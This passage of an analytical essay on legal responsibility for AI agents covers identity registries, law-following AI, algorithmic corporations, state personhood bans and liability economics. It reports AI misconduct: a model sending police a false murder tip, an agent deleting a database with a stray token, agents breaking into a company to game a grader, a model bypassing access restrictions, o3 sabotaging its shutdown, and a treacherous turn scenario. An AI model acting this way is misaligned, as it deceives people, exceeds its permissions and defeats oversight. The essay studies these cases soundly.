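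Sub-agents that share their parent's connection inherit its link to the owner without registering separately, which matters for long tasks. A trace would still reach the owner, but it might not show which sub-agent did the damage.

The European Union's AI Act provides for a database that, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*, covers only the high-risk systems listed in an annex to the act and records each system and its provider. A hiring system would be in it, but a purchasing agent probably wouldn't. Each entry describes a product, so it wouldn't tell a rejected applicant which running copy of the system made the decision or what instructions that copy had.

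The United States has no federal law on AI identity. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, has published a concept paper on the subject. Otsuka and colleagues report that the paper identifies five areas to work on but doesn't explain how to build a system. In February 2026, a centre within NIST began an initiative on standards for AI agents. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes a bill, the AI AGENT Act, that would direct NIST to identify standards for how agents prove their identity to online platforms.

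Private schemes already operate. ERC-8004, a standard for public blockchains, has one registry for agents' identities, another for client feedback and a third for independent checks of agents' work. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that each agent is registered as a token that its owner can transfer, with a public file stating what the agent is and can do. The record can show which digital wallet holds the token, but that does not provide a name and address for serving legal papers.

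Many companies can't yet tell their own agents apart. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9 per cent of organisations treat agents as having their own identities. Another 45.6 per cent run them on shared access keys, and the rest lend them employees' credentials. If five agents share one key and one of them deletes a file, the access log may show only that somebody with the key did it. Companies can fix this without waiting for a national registry, and most of them should probably start there.

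Platforms and AI companies are also fighting over who controls the credentials. Amazon has argued that an agent from the AI company Perplexity may not enter the parts of Amazon's site that are closed to it, even if a customer tells it to. JOLT Digest, a Harvard publication on law and technology, presents the dispute as a choice between credentials that each platform controls and portable ones that work everywhere. The choice affects competition as well as safety, because a platform that issues credentials can refuse them to its rivals' agents.

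### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police website. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a murder. *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (Prokerala, 2026) quotes the tip: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." The model left the name and contact fields blank.

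The tip ended up marked as spam. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact.

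Suppose the model had carried an ID and the police website had checked it. The website would have learned within seconds that the witness was an AI agent, which can't have seen anyone in the area, and could have rejected the form. How much more the police learned would depend on the scheme:

| Scheme | What the police would have learned | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens like those of South and colleagues | That the agent was acting for Anthropic, and whether it had permission to submit forms | At once |
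| A pseudonymous identifier with a third-party registry | That the agent had a registered owner, and Anthropic's name on request | At once for the first, perhaps days or longer for the second |
| A system like China's | That the agent had a verified owner | At once, but the name only after a legal authority had compelled two agencies |

None of these schemes would have explained why the model made up a sighting. Only Anthropic's records could help with that.

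All of this assumes the website asks for an ID. A police form that accepts anonymous tips is useful to witnesses who are afraid, but an agent that shows no ID looks just like one of them. To keep such agents out, the police would have to make every visitor prove they are human, which might put off the people they most want to hear from. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that ID systems can create this kind of friction.

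A lighter rule would avoid the problem. AI companies could attach IDs to everything their agents send, and websites could check for IDs without requiring them. This wouldn't stop a criminal, but it would probably have caught this tip, because Anthropic was running an ordinary exercise and had no reason to hide.

An ID might also have shortened the 81 days, though less directly. The police had no reason to trace the owner of something they took for spam, and an ID doesn't make a company read its own logs. But in another of Chan and colleagues' examples, services that notice an agent misbehaving use its ID to alert the company running it, which can investigate and shut it down. If the police website had automatically notified Anthropic of each rejected form, the company could have known about the tip the same day.

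Ownership was unusually simple in this case because Anthropic had trained the model, deployed it and given it the task. Anthropic could also have prevented the tip by blocking the model from submitting forms on live websites, which would not have required an agent ID.

### Stolen IDs and agents that never register

A thief who copies an agent's credential can act in its owner's name, so *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* recommends against shared secrets and in favour of credentials that an agent can use only by proving that it holds a private key. In the PocketOS deletion, the coding agent could use a token it found in an unrelated file because the token worked for anyone who held it. If the cloud provider had tied the token to another program's key, the agent couldn't have used it without finding that key too.

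Private keys can also leak, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that IDs inherit the security flaws of the authorities that certify them. If a thief uses a stolen ID, the registry will point to an innocent owner. Chan and colleagues seem right to conclude that an ID should not be the only evidence in an investigation.

Copying is a separate problem. A company can run one model as thousands of agents at once, and Otsuka and colleagues point out that nobody can guarantee a copy is unique without tying it to particular hardware. Thin identity is still useful here because a thousand copies using one credential all lead back to the same company, though the company will struggle to work out which copy did what.

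Agents that carry no ID are the harder cases. Broughel, in *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents*, objects that "compliance costs fall only on the compliant" and that ID schemes mostly catch agents that were law-abiding anyway. Broughel also supplies much of the reply. Banks have to identify their customers, and although criminals use false names and shell companies, few people conclude that banks should stop checking.

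Open-weight models make evasion easier. Anyone can download them and then use or modify them outside the developer's control (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*). Users don't have to go through a company that could issue or revoke an ID. Honest users could still get an ID if a free service issued them automatically, as Let's Encrypt does with security certificates for websites. Chan and colleagues suggest this partly so that people who run their own agents aren't locked out.

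When users are dishonest, whoever controls something the agent needs has to do the checking. A bank can refuse to open an account for an unidentified agent, whether the agent runs in a data centre or on a laptop. This works for money, telephone lines and rented computing power. It hardly works for email or web forms, which accept text from anyone. It doesn't work at all when an agent breaks in, so requiring an ID gains a website very little if there is another way in. The same report from Anthropic describes Claude getting around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee.

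### Privacy, cost and false assurance

The activity of an agent that works for someone for months reveals a lot about that person. If the agent shows the same ID everywhere, companies can combine their records and track that person across the internet, as they do with cookies. Chan and colleagues also worry that governments could force companies to reveal users' identities, and that services might use the extra information to rank people unfairly.

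The Chinese system and the workshop's design both respond by hiding the owner's identity from businesses. This protects owners from companies but gives much weaker protection against a state that controls the process. It also makes it harder for victims to seek redress. If a supplier loses $6,000 to a stranger's agent, a court order to identify the owner may cost more than the loss. As a compromise, the registry could forward complaints, so that the supplier can demand an explanation without learning the owner's name. If the owner doesn't reply by a deadline, the registry could release the name.

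The expense of registering is easier to deal with, because requirements can vary with the stakes. People show ID to open a bank account but not to pay cash in a shop, and Hadfield and colleagues would treat agents similarly. A sub-agent that spends two seconds looking up the price of screws doesn't need the same paperwork as one that can sign a contract. Automatic registration would also keep the cost of each additional agent low, though small websites would still have to install software that checks IDs.

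False assurance seems a more serious objection. A valid ID identifies who is behind an agent but doesn't show that the agent is honest. The email with the made-up quote could have carried a valid credential, and the supplier might have trusted the email more because of it. Otsuka and colleagues argue more generally that verifying what an agent is can't guarantee what it will do, since the same model can respond differently to the same input.

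The information attached to an ID can also be out of date. Chan et al. noted in 2024 that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described its safety. He et al. acknowledge that the registered owner found by tracing may be a "straw principal", a real legal person who lent their name but isn't the one responsible. Registries could reduce these problems by showing only a few facts that they have checked, with the date of each check. A "verified" badge with no description of what was checked would be worse than a plain number.

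### Number plates and company registers

Registering a thing doesn't imply that it is more than a tool. Cars carry number plates so that the police can find the person who should answer for a crash, and Hadfield points out that American law also requires the registration of pesticides and medical devices. Defenders of the tool view have good reason to support agent IDs, because a rule like California's AB 316 stops a defendant from blaming the agent but doesn't help a victim who can't find the defendant.

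Some registers do more than trace an owner. Registering a company, for example, creates a legal person. Hadfield thinks the law may eventually treat AI agents as legal persons, and says they would need a registry then too. Werbach describes registration as creating a new kind of legal object, with limited liability as one incentive to register. Registering a car, by contrast, does not limit its owner's liability. Someone who holds the tool view can accept Werbach's basic tier and still object to any tier that reduces owners' liability.

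Reputation systems come closer to treating an agent as something with a character of its own. Under ERC-8004, clients' feedback is attached to the agent, and the agent's token can be transferred to a new owner. Someone who buys a well-rated agent may be able to immediately change its instructions or underlying model and keep the rating, even though the feedback was about the earlier configuration. Feedback about an agent's honesty would be more reliable if it were also attached to the people who configure the agent.

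A car's number plate needs only a number, but an agent's ID also needs fields for its permissions, their expiry date, the agent that started it and the agents it has started, because an agent can choose tasks and delegate them to other agents. Whoever designs those fields has to accept that the system acts in ways its owner did not specify, which is hard to reconcile with saying it has no agency at all. The ID still has to be traceable to a person or a company.

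## Legal duties or assets for agents themselves

A victim can use an agent's ID to find its owner, but the owner may have done nothing wrong, and the agent may do the same thing again. Some scholars therefore want the law to apply to AI agents directly. *How to Count AIs*, by Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, cites an early version of this idea. In a February 2017 resolution, the European Parliament suggested liability for a class of "electronic persons". The resolution was only a recommendation, and the European Union has since extended product liability to the companies that provide AI systems.

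Three current proposals depart from the tool view. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) would give AI agents legal duties but no rights. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib would let AI agents run a new kind of company that people own. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can assign separately. None of these proposals depends on AI systems being conscious.

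### Duties without rights

O'Keefe and colleagues call an entity a "legal actor" if the law recognises that it can act and imposes duties on it. A legal person also has rights. People in comas already have legal rights without duties. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that duties can exist without rights too, so an AI agent that can read a statute and change its behaviour could be required to obey it without being able to own property or sue. They acknowledge that the historical precedent is slavery, which they reject as a model. They also wonder whether people would keep withholding rights from agents that had become important to the economy.

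O'Keefe and colleagues answer the objection that AI is a mere tool by comparing it to a knife. They say we should blame a stabbing on the person who did it, but if a knife could detect that someone was about to commit murder with it and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. The example is persuasive, but in practice the requirement would fall on whoever makes the knives. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this for AI, and say that developers and principals should have to ensure that their agents follow the law. A defender of the tool view could support that rule as a design standard without calling AI agents "legal actors".

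Treating the agent as a legal actor does help to specify the standard, because developers could ask what the law would require of a human doing the same job instead of needing a separate list of forbidden outputs. Lawmakers already make this comparison. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a Rhode Island bill that would make developers of certain models strictly liable when a model injures outsiders through conduct that would be negligence or an intentional tort if an adult human did it. Kolt (2026) notes in *Superintelligence and Law* that California and New York statutes on frontier models refer to conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. Kolt adds that agents will in practice either comply with the law or break it, whatever their legal status.

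The comparison also helps answer whether the purchasing sub-agent "knew" it was lying. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an intention is largely a plan or disposition to bring something about. If the sub-agent invented the quote to get a discount, it arguably intended to deceive the supplier, even if it felt nothing.

A law-following agent would refuse to invent the quote even if the employee had asked for it. That refusal protects even a supplier who would never have discovered the lie, which liability can't do. O'Keefe and colleagues are most worried about governments, where immunity rules often prevent lawsuits after officials break the law. A human clerk may refuse an illegal order, but an "AI henchman", their term for an agent that is loyal but not law-abiding, would carry it out. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) traces the proposal to agency law, which assumes that human agents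 keep their own duty to obey the law, so that principals can't profit by passing harms on to others.

However, an agent can know a rule and still break it, as some of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that it may be difficult to make advanced agents obey the law reliably. If training fails and the agent owns nothing, a court has no assets to take from it.

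### A company that AI agents run

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib want to give AI agents something to lose. Their argument has four premises:

1. People can't fully control their agents, so penalties for people alone will leave some harm undeterred.
2. AI agents pursue goals and will change course if a loss would get in the way of those goals.
3. A penalty works only if it reaches the agent that did wrong.
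4. If AI agents control resources they need, they will organise themselves into lasting units with stable goals, which penalties can reach.

They conclude that the law should create the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which could own property, make contracts and appear in court in its own name. AI agents would run it, but people would own it and have to disclose their ownership. The owner would give a secret digital key to an AI manager, which could issue limited permissions to other agents. Any action signed with the A-corp's credentials would count as the A-corp's own, so it could never argue that a sub-agent had exceeded its authority.

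Suppose the manufacturer sets up an A-corp with $50,000 to buy its parts. If a sub-agent invents a quote and the supplier wins its $6,000 back, the money comes out of the funds the AI manager needs for parts and computing time. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib expect a competent manager to anticipate this and supervise its sub-agents.

The premise about control is well supported. An agent's goals come from its training data, the rewards it received in training, the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and whatever it encounters while working, and no one person sees all of these. *How to Count AIs* compares the problem to a Wal-Mart employee who commits murder. The company can rarely foresee such a crime, so the law also punishes the murderer, who can prevent it by not committing it. The comparison is weaker for a deleted database, because a company can remove an agent's ability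 to delete one, while Wal-Mart can't remove an employee's ability to hurt people. It fits the false quote better, because a purchasing agent has to send messages to do its job.

Thick identity is meant to ensure that a penalty reaches the right agent. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and a court that always blames Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna may confess to protect Betty, and the court has to punish both. A penalty therefore has to follow the boundaries of an agent's goals, but nobody knows where those boundaries are when one agent starts 17 copies of itself and consults models from other companies.

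An experiment by Palisade Research, which the article cites, suggests that a court couldn't assume that every running copy of a model is a separate agent. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when told to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib infer that some models care about their copies. However, these are older models, and the wording may have had other effects.

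### Would a lawsuit deter the purchasing agent?

AI agents adapt to obstacles and disincentives. If a software library is missing, they find another, and if a computer is slow, they move the work elsewhere. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reason that a legal penalty will likewise influence an agent that learns of it, even if the agent places no value on obeying the law. They invite sceptical readers to try their interactive simulation, in which language models respond to changing legal incentives.

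This is fairly weak evidence about long tasks. A model that picks the better option from a list of payoffs has shown only that it can compare payoffs. The purchasing agent would have to think of the lawsuit unprompted, estimate its likelihood and care about a loss that might come long after its task had ended. Its goal was to cut costs within three weeks, and a court judgment two years later wouldn't interfere with that.

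Even an agent that reasoned perfectly might lie. If suppliers discover one in 20 invented quotes and then recover their $6,000, each lie has an expected penalty of $300 and an expected gain of $6,000. To cancel that gain, damages would have to reach $120,000 per discovered lie, more than twice what this A-corp owns.

The July attack is better evidence, because those agents did expect to be disqualified for cheating. That expectation changed their behaviour, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib would predict, but many of the agents responded by breaking into another company to find out how the grader worked. People evade penalties too, and the law still deters them if they are caught often enough. Catching AI agents often enough would require better monitoring, and agents are becoming harder to monitor.

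### What property might do to agents

The claim that property would organise agents into stable units relies on two mechanisms, incentives and selection. First, an AI manager that needs the A-corp's money will share full control only with agents whose goals match its own and will give others narrow permissions, much as a company's founders choose partners who share their vision but hire stock clerks who don't. Second, if a manager gives full control to an agent with different goals, that agent may spend the A-corp's money on its own projects until the A-corp can't pay for computing time. Over the years, the surviving A-corps would be those that act like a single agent. Courts could then penalise an A-corp without knowing how many agents it contained or what goals any of them had.

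This is an ingenious way around a hard philosophical problem. But selection favours A-corps that stay solvent, whether or not they are honest, and one that lies and is rarely caught will do well. Human companies face the same pressure, and competition did not correct the English Channel ferry company's sloppiness before its ship sank. Outsiders would bear much of the harm while badly run A-corps were failing.

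Human ownership creates another difficulty, because an AI manager has less reason to protect profits if the owner can withdraw them all. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib acknowledge in a footnote that an owner might take everything and close the A-corp. They suggest that owners of a successful A-corp might instead pay its AI agents a kind of salary by letting them spend some of its assets on their own goals. The manufacturer would then be funding projects that nobody there had asked for, which is very different from using a tool.

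Giving AI agents money might also increase the danger. AI safety researchers worry about a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well only until it is powerful enough that it no longer has to. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply that misaligned agents would seek resources anyway, and that legal authorities can monitor and confiscate what an A-corp holds openly. They also argue that agents with a legal way to gain resources would have less reason to go rogue, and that A-corps that benefited from trade would have reason to act together against rogue agents.

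The point about confiscation is reasonable as long as the agent has no hidden funds. But making agents easy to deter can conflict with making them safe. An agent that wants only to finish a three-week task has little reason to fear a later lawsuit, but also little reason to hoard money or resist being switched off. An agent with lasting goals that values resources as a means to them is easier to deter, but more dangerous if deterrence fails. The main weakness of the A-corp proposal seems to me to be that it works best with this more dangerous kind of agent.

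Critics also worry that A-corps could gradually take control of much of the economy. *How to Count AIs* answers that the profits from automation will quite possibly go to a few AI companies if not to A-corps, and that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. It notes that people would still have the vote. But rich companies already influence the politicians who set their taxes, and rich A-corps might as well.

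### Owners who hide behind artificial persons

The best-known objection to AI personhood is mainly about how people would use it. Ning and Ding report that Joanna Bryson and her co-authors Diamantis and Grant warn of "responsibility laundering", in which people use autonomous proxies to avoid responsibility. The law professor Lynn LoPucki has argued that algorithms should be banned from running businesses because such businesses would be useful mostly for crime.

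The A-corp appears open to this objection because Arbel, Goldstein and Salib favour limited liability, under which owners normally lose only what they have invested. The manufacturer could put $500 into its A-corp and let it negotiate with every supplier.

They reply that owners would have to disclose their identity, which many American states don't require of the owners of a limited liability company (LLC). They add that courts can "pierce the veil", making owners pay personally, if a company has too little capital or if its owners mix its money with their own or use it to hide fraud. Owners who order wrongdoing remain liable for it, as do people who negligently create a harmful AI system. A legislature could also require each A-corp to hold minimum assets, insurance or a bond.

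The table shows what the supplier could collect under different rules, assuming that the lie counts as a civil wrong.

| Arrangement | What the supplier could collect |
|---|---|
| No A-corp, and the law treats the agent like an employee | $6,000 from the manufacturer, even if it was careful |
| An A-corp with $500 and limited liability | $500, unless a court pierces the veil |
| An A-corp with limited liability and a $10,000 bond | $6,000 |
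| An A-corp with $500 and an owner who is fully liable | $500 from the A-corp and $5,500 from the manufacturer |

Disclosure lets the supplier identify whom to sue, but piercing the corporate veil could easily cost more than $6,000 in legal fees. A bond is much more useful to a victim with a small claim, but it covers harm only up to its value, and owners with little at stake may take too little care.

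Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue that limited liability would encourage people to adopt A-corps, and that making owners pay for harm they couldn't practicably have prevented deters nothing. The second reason leaves out the decision to deploy the agent, which the owner could have made differently. The first would matter less if the law made A-corps compulsory, as they think it eventually should for AI agents that deal with the public. They also say they are open to lawmakers abolishing limited liability if experience supports doing so. An A-corp with a fully liable owner looks like the better version, because it would keep whatever deterrent effect the A-corp has on its agents and avoid most of the laundering objection.

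### State laws against AI personhood

Several American states have ruled out AI personhood in advance. *Idaho Legislation* reproduces section 5-346 of the Idaho Code, which took effect in 2022 and under which artificial intelligence, environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. According to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy, a Tennessee bill excluding AI from the legal meaning of "person" became law in April 2026.

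Some of the sponsors' reasons are close to those of Bryson and her co-authors. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* quotes Cody Maynard, the sponsor of an Oklahoma bill, as saying that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would". The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that the bill, which passed Oklahoma's House by 94 votes to 2, is meant to stop companies from shifting blame for accidents onto the AI. James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026) reports that Adrielle Camuel, a Kentucky Democrat, is introducing a bill that would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability. Other sponsors had different concerns. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions companies that had appointed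 robots as chief executives and people who had tried to run chatbots for public office.

These laws do less to prevent responsibility laundering than their sponsors may hope. Idaho's statute preserves the legal status of companies and other business entities that the state recognised before July 2022. An owner who wants to avoid liability can therefore form an ordinary LLC, put very little money in it and let an AI agent make its decisions. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that existing company law allows software to control a company in this way. Tennessee denies algorithms legal personhood, but it also has a statute recognising organisations that an algorithm governs, so an algorithm there may be able to run a legal person.

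It is less clear whether Idaho could create A-corps without changing its law. The A-corp would be the legal person, not the AI agents that run it, but the clause protecting existing business entities wouldn't cover a new type of company. Law-following AI should be compatible with Idaho's ban on AI personhood, since it doesn't require AI agents to be legal persons. The ban doesn't by itself make anyone pay. If the supplier sued in Idaho, section 5-346 would stop the manufacturer from presenting its agent as a legal person, but the supplier would still have to prove its claim against the manufacturer.

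Some bills go further and declare that AI is not sentient. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* would do so for all purposes of state law, and the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* has a similar aim. The Regulatory Review objects that such laws permanently settle an open scientific question. It suggests that they expire after ten years unless renewed, or that a new scientific assessment trigger a review. That would be sensible, but legislators could also leave the question alone. They can make owners responsible for an AI system without deciding whether it feels anything, just as they can make a dog's owner liable for a bite without denying that the dog feels pain.

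### Agents with no identifiable owner

An AI agent could outlast everyone who might be held responsible for it. Leibo and colleagues imagine one that earns enough money to pay for its own servers, keeps running after its owner dies, and harms someone years later. In another of their examples, programmers around the world contribute to an open-source agent, and nobody can trace the harm it causes to any one of them.

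Leibo and colleagues propose borrowing from maritime law. Shipowners are often abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies, so courts can arrest the ship itself and hear a claim against it. If no owner defends the ship, the court can sell it to pay the claim. They suggest a court could likewise seize an ownerless agent's money or "arrest" its software. The agent would need a stable address, such as a registration or a cryptographic identifier, so that people could find it and hold it to its obligations.

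This differs from the A-corp, which must have a human owner. It also allows for people to have obligations to an AI system. Leibo and colleagues point to New Zealand's Whanganui River, which became a legal person in 2017 in recognition of its place in the lives of local Māori. They ask whether a family that had consulted an AI version of a dead grandmother for decades might one day see it as an ancestor with a claim to their care. A society could treat an AI like the ship without accepting the grandmother's claim, since the parts of the bundle are meant to be separable. But companies that sell AI companions would have an interest in blurring the difference between the two cases, and Leibo and colleagues warn that such products can exploit people's emotional attachment.

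Comparing an ownerless agent to a ship is useful but incomplete. A ship is valuable and can be in only one harbour at a time, whereas software may own nothing, and a court that seizes one copy may leave others running. Arresting a ship also doesn't require treating it as more than a thing. O'Keefe and colleagues note that a lawsuit against a thing really concerns the legal relations between people and that thing. A defender of the tool view could therefore support letting courts seize an agent's funds and compensate its victims without granting it personhood.

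Under the tool view, more people can also be held responsible than the example suggests. When an owner dies, their property ordinarily passes to heirs or the state, and this would include the agent's software and savings. If an agent has escaped from a company, the company can be liable for letting it escape. An agent would be truly ownerless if somebody released it anonymously or nobody could trace its origins. In that case, a person is still responsible under the tool view, but nobody can identify that person, and the victim gets nothing from them.

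Personhood would help that victim only if the agent had assets a court could reach, and then a rule allowing courts to seize them would probably work as well. To stop further harm, a government would have to rely on the companies that sell the agent computing power or hold its money. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a registry in which every AI system is a legal object tied to at least one identified person or company, so an ownerless agent would have no valid registration to show these companies. But the paper also warns that AI models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to data centres. If an agent can run on other people's computers without their knowledge, no supplier can cut it off, and the last people who could have prevented the harm are those who built or released it.

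## Who has reason to invest in safety under each rule

Someone who expects to pay for a harm has a reason to prevent it, so a liability rule affects what people do before anything goes wrong. Economists assume that self-interested people will spend money on a precaution only if it costs less than the amount it cuts from the damages they expect to pay. The Learned Hand formula uses similar arithmetic, but to judge what a careful party should have done.

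### A $100,000 safeguard

Suppose an AI agent controls the pumps at a chemical plant, and there is a 5 per cent chance that a wrong command will cause a leak that does $10 million of damage to the neighbours. A safeguard that blocks dangerous commands costs $100,000 and reduces the chance to 2 per cent. It cuts the expected damage by $300,000, from $500,000 to $200,000, so it is well worth buying.

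Whether anyone buys it depends on who expects to pay for the leak. A party with assets *A* that would owe a share *s* of a harm *H* buys the safeguard if:

cost < (fall in probability) × (*s* × *H* or *A*, whichever is smaller)

A developer that bears a tenth of the harm would owe $1 million for a leak. The safeguard saves it 3 per cent of that, or $30,000, so it declines the safeguard. It would accept if its share were more than a third. A developer that bears all the harm but has only $2 million in assets can't lose more than that, so the safeguard saves it $60,000 and it also declines.

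The chance of getting caught matters in the same way. If victims can trace only one leak in four to the agent, the safeguard saves even a rich developer that would owe the full amount just $75,000 on average. Detection is probably the biggest problem in the purchasing-agent case, because the supplier does not know that anyone deceived it. Doubt about the law has a similar effect. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) cites legal experts who say that few precedents establish who pays for the damage or how careful a company has to be. A developer that sees a 30 per cent chance of losing in court values the safeguard at $90,000 and leaves it out.

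Splitting liability can also leave every company with too little reason to act. If four companies would each owe a quarter, the safeguard saves each of them $75,000, so none buys it alone. They could agree to share its cost, but each would prefer the others to pay.

The example understates developers' incentive to invest in safety because it assumes a single plant. A developer that sells the same agent to 100 plants may be able to build the safeguard once. Even if it bears only a tenth of the harm, it saves $30,000 per plant, so the safeguard has paid for itself by the fourth plant. A small share of liability may therefore be enough to make developers fix a general flaw in a model. It won't give them enough reason to take precautions that each customer needs separately, such as searching that customer's files for stray access tokens.

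The model also assumes that companies know the probabilities and care only about money. Before July 2026 nobody had good figures for how often agents break out of a test environment, and a company may fear bad publicity more than a lawsuit. The arithmetic is much more useful for comparing rules than for predicting what a particular company will spend.

### Users, deployers, developers or the agent's own company

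The table applies four rules to the example. It assumes that the employee who gave the agent its task has $200,000 in savings, that the plant's owner and the developer can each pay the full $10 million, and that the agent's own company, an A-corp or something like it, has $500,000 and no insurance.

| Who pays | Most it can lose | What the safeguard saves it | Does it buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | $200,000 | $6,000 | No |
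| The deployer | $10 million | $300,000 | Yes |
| The developer | $10 million | $300,000 | Yes |
| The agent's own company | $500,000 | $15,000 | No |

Making the user pay looks like the worst rule, and the employee probably couldn't install the safeguard anyway. The rule makes more sense when the user is a business that chose the agent, set its permissions and checks its work, but that business is also a deployer.

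A deployer-pays rule works well for precautions at the plant. It can also give the developer an indirect reason to invest in safety, since the plant's owner should be willing to pay up to $300,000 more for an agent with the safeguard built in. The economist Ronald Coase is known for arguing more generally that it doesn't matter much which party the law makes liable if the parties can bargain easily. But this only works if the plant's owner can tell a safer agent from a riskier one, and developers know far more about how their models behave in testing. A developer with a strong market position may also write a contract that makes customers pay for everything.

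Under a developer-pays rule, deployers may stop taking care. If Anthropic or Cursor had to pay for all the harm the PocketOS deletion did to car rental firms, a company in PocketOS's position would have less reason to check for tokens an agent could use before deploying it. The usual remedy is to let the developer recover part of the money from a careless deployer.

A model bill that the Future of Life Institute (2026) published in July takes this approach. Developers, distributors and deployers would be jointly and severally liable, and each one's final share would depend on its contribution to the harm. If the plant's owner went bankrupt, the developer would have to cover the owner's share too, which gives it a reason to care about who buys its agents. The bill would also void contracts between businesses that shift a frontier developer's liability onto others. This would protect small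 customers from one-sided terms, but it would also rule out sensible deals in which a large, well-informed deployer accepts a risk it can control better than the developer.

People outside these contracts can't bargain. Herbosch contrasts a driver who chooses to use an autonomous vehicle with a hospital patient who doesn't know that an AI system is involved. The driver can weigh the risk against the price, but the patient, like the plant's neighbours, depends entirely on someone else having a reason to be careful.

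Agent-entity-pays does badly in the table because the entity has few assets. A $10 million bond would guarantee that the neighbours get paid, but whether it led to a safeguard would depend on how the issuer priced the bond.

### Negligence and strict liability

In this example, negligence gives a plant owner a stronger reason to buy the safeguard than strict liability does. A court applying the Hand formula would consider it careless to skip a $100,000 precaution that saves $300,000. Under negligence, an owner that skips it therefore expects to pay $500,000, while one that buys it expects to pay nothing for the leaks that still happen. Buying the safeguard reduces the owner's expected liability by $500,000 under negligence but only $300,000 under strict liability, because strict liability makes even a careful owner pay for the remaining leaks.

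The weakness of negligence is that the owner doesn't pay for those remaining leaks. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that the choice of rule affects how much people engage in a risky activity. Suppose using the agent is worth $250,000 to the plant, which would otherwise run its pumps safely by hand. Under negligence, the owner spends $100,000 on the safeguard, keeps $150,000 and uses the agent. But the neighbours still face $200,000 of expected damage, so the agent costs society $50,000 more than it brings in. Under strict liability, the owner would have to pay that $200,000 too, and so would not use the agent.

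This matters a lot for AI agents because a company can go from ten agents to ten thousand in an afternoon. Even if each agent is as careful as a court could require, the total harm still grows with the number of agents.

To find negligence, a court also has to know which precaution was missing. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, has the same problem, even though it treats AI systems as products. Under the text on Congress.wiki, a claimant who alleges a defective design normally has to prove that the developer could have reduced a foreseeable risk with a reasonable alternative design. A victim can prove this if the fix was a confirmation prompt, but it is far harder if the fix was two more years of research into why models deceive people and nobody has done that research. Strict liability gives a developer some reason to fund the research, because the developer pays for the harm whether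 or not anyone can name the missing precaution.

The main objection to strict liability is that it would discourage useful AI. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI replies that it only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. That is a good reply if developers also collect the benefits, but often they don't. Herbosch counts benefits that go to outsiders among the few features that set some AI systems apart from ordinary products. If the plant's agent also prevented $100,000 of pollution a year and nobody paid the owner for this, its total value would be $350,000 against total costs of $300,000, and strict liability would wrongly lead the owner to keep it switched off. A subsidy for cleaner air would fix that while keeping the owner liable for the leaks, but legislators would have to provide one.

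The line between the rules has blurred in American politics. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, wants product liability to discipline AI companies instead of a government approval system. That could mean strict liability or something close to negligence, depending on which product rules a court applies, and the two give companies rather different reasons to invest in safety.

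### Companies that cannot pay

Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell argued that such parties take too little care and do too much of the risky activity, because their victims bear part of the loss.

In the plant example, an owner needs more than about $3.3 million in assets before the safeguard is worth buying under strict liability. Under negligence, it needs only a little over $2 million, because a careful owner owes no damages. An owner with $2.5 million would therefore buy the safeguard under negligence, where it saves $125,000, but not under strict liability, where it saves only $75,000. This result is awkward for people who want strict liability for small companies with powerful agents, and it suggests that they should also ask for other requirements, such as minimum assets or insurance.

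The largest developers could easily pay for a leak at one plant. The people who run agents may be unable to pay for the damage they cause, since a two-person firm can now rent an agent capable of doing damage worth many times what the firm owns. A rich company can also limit the assets it puts at risk by placing its agents in a subsidiary that owns very little.

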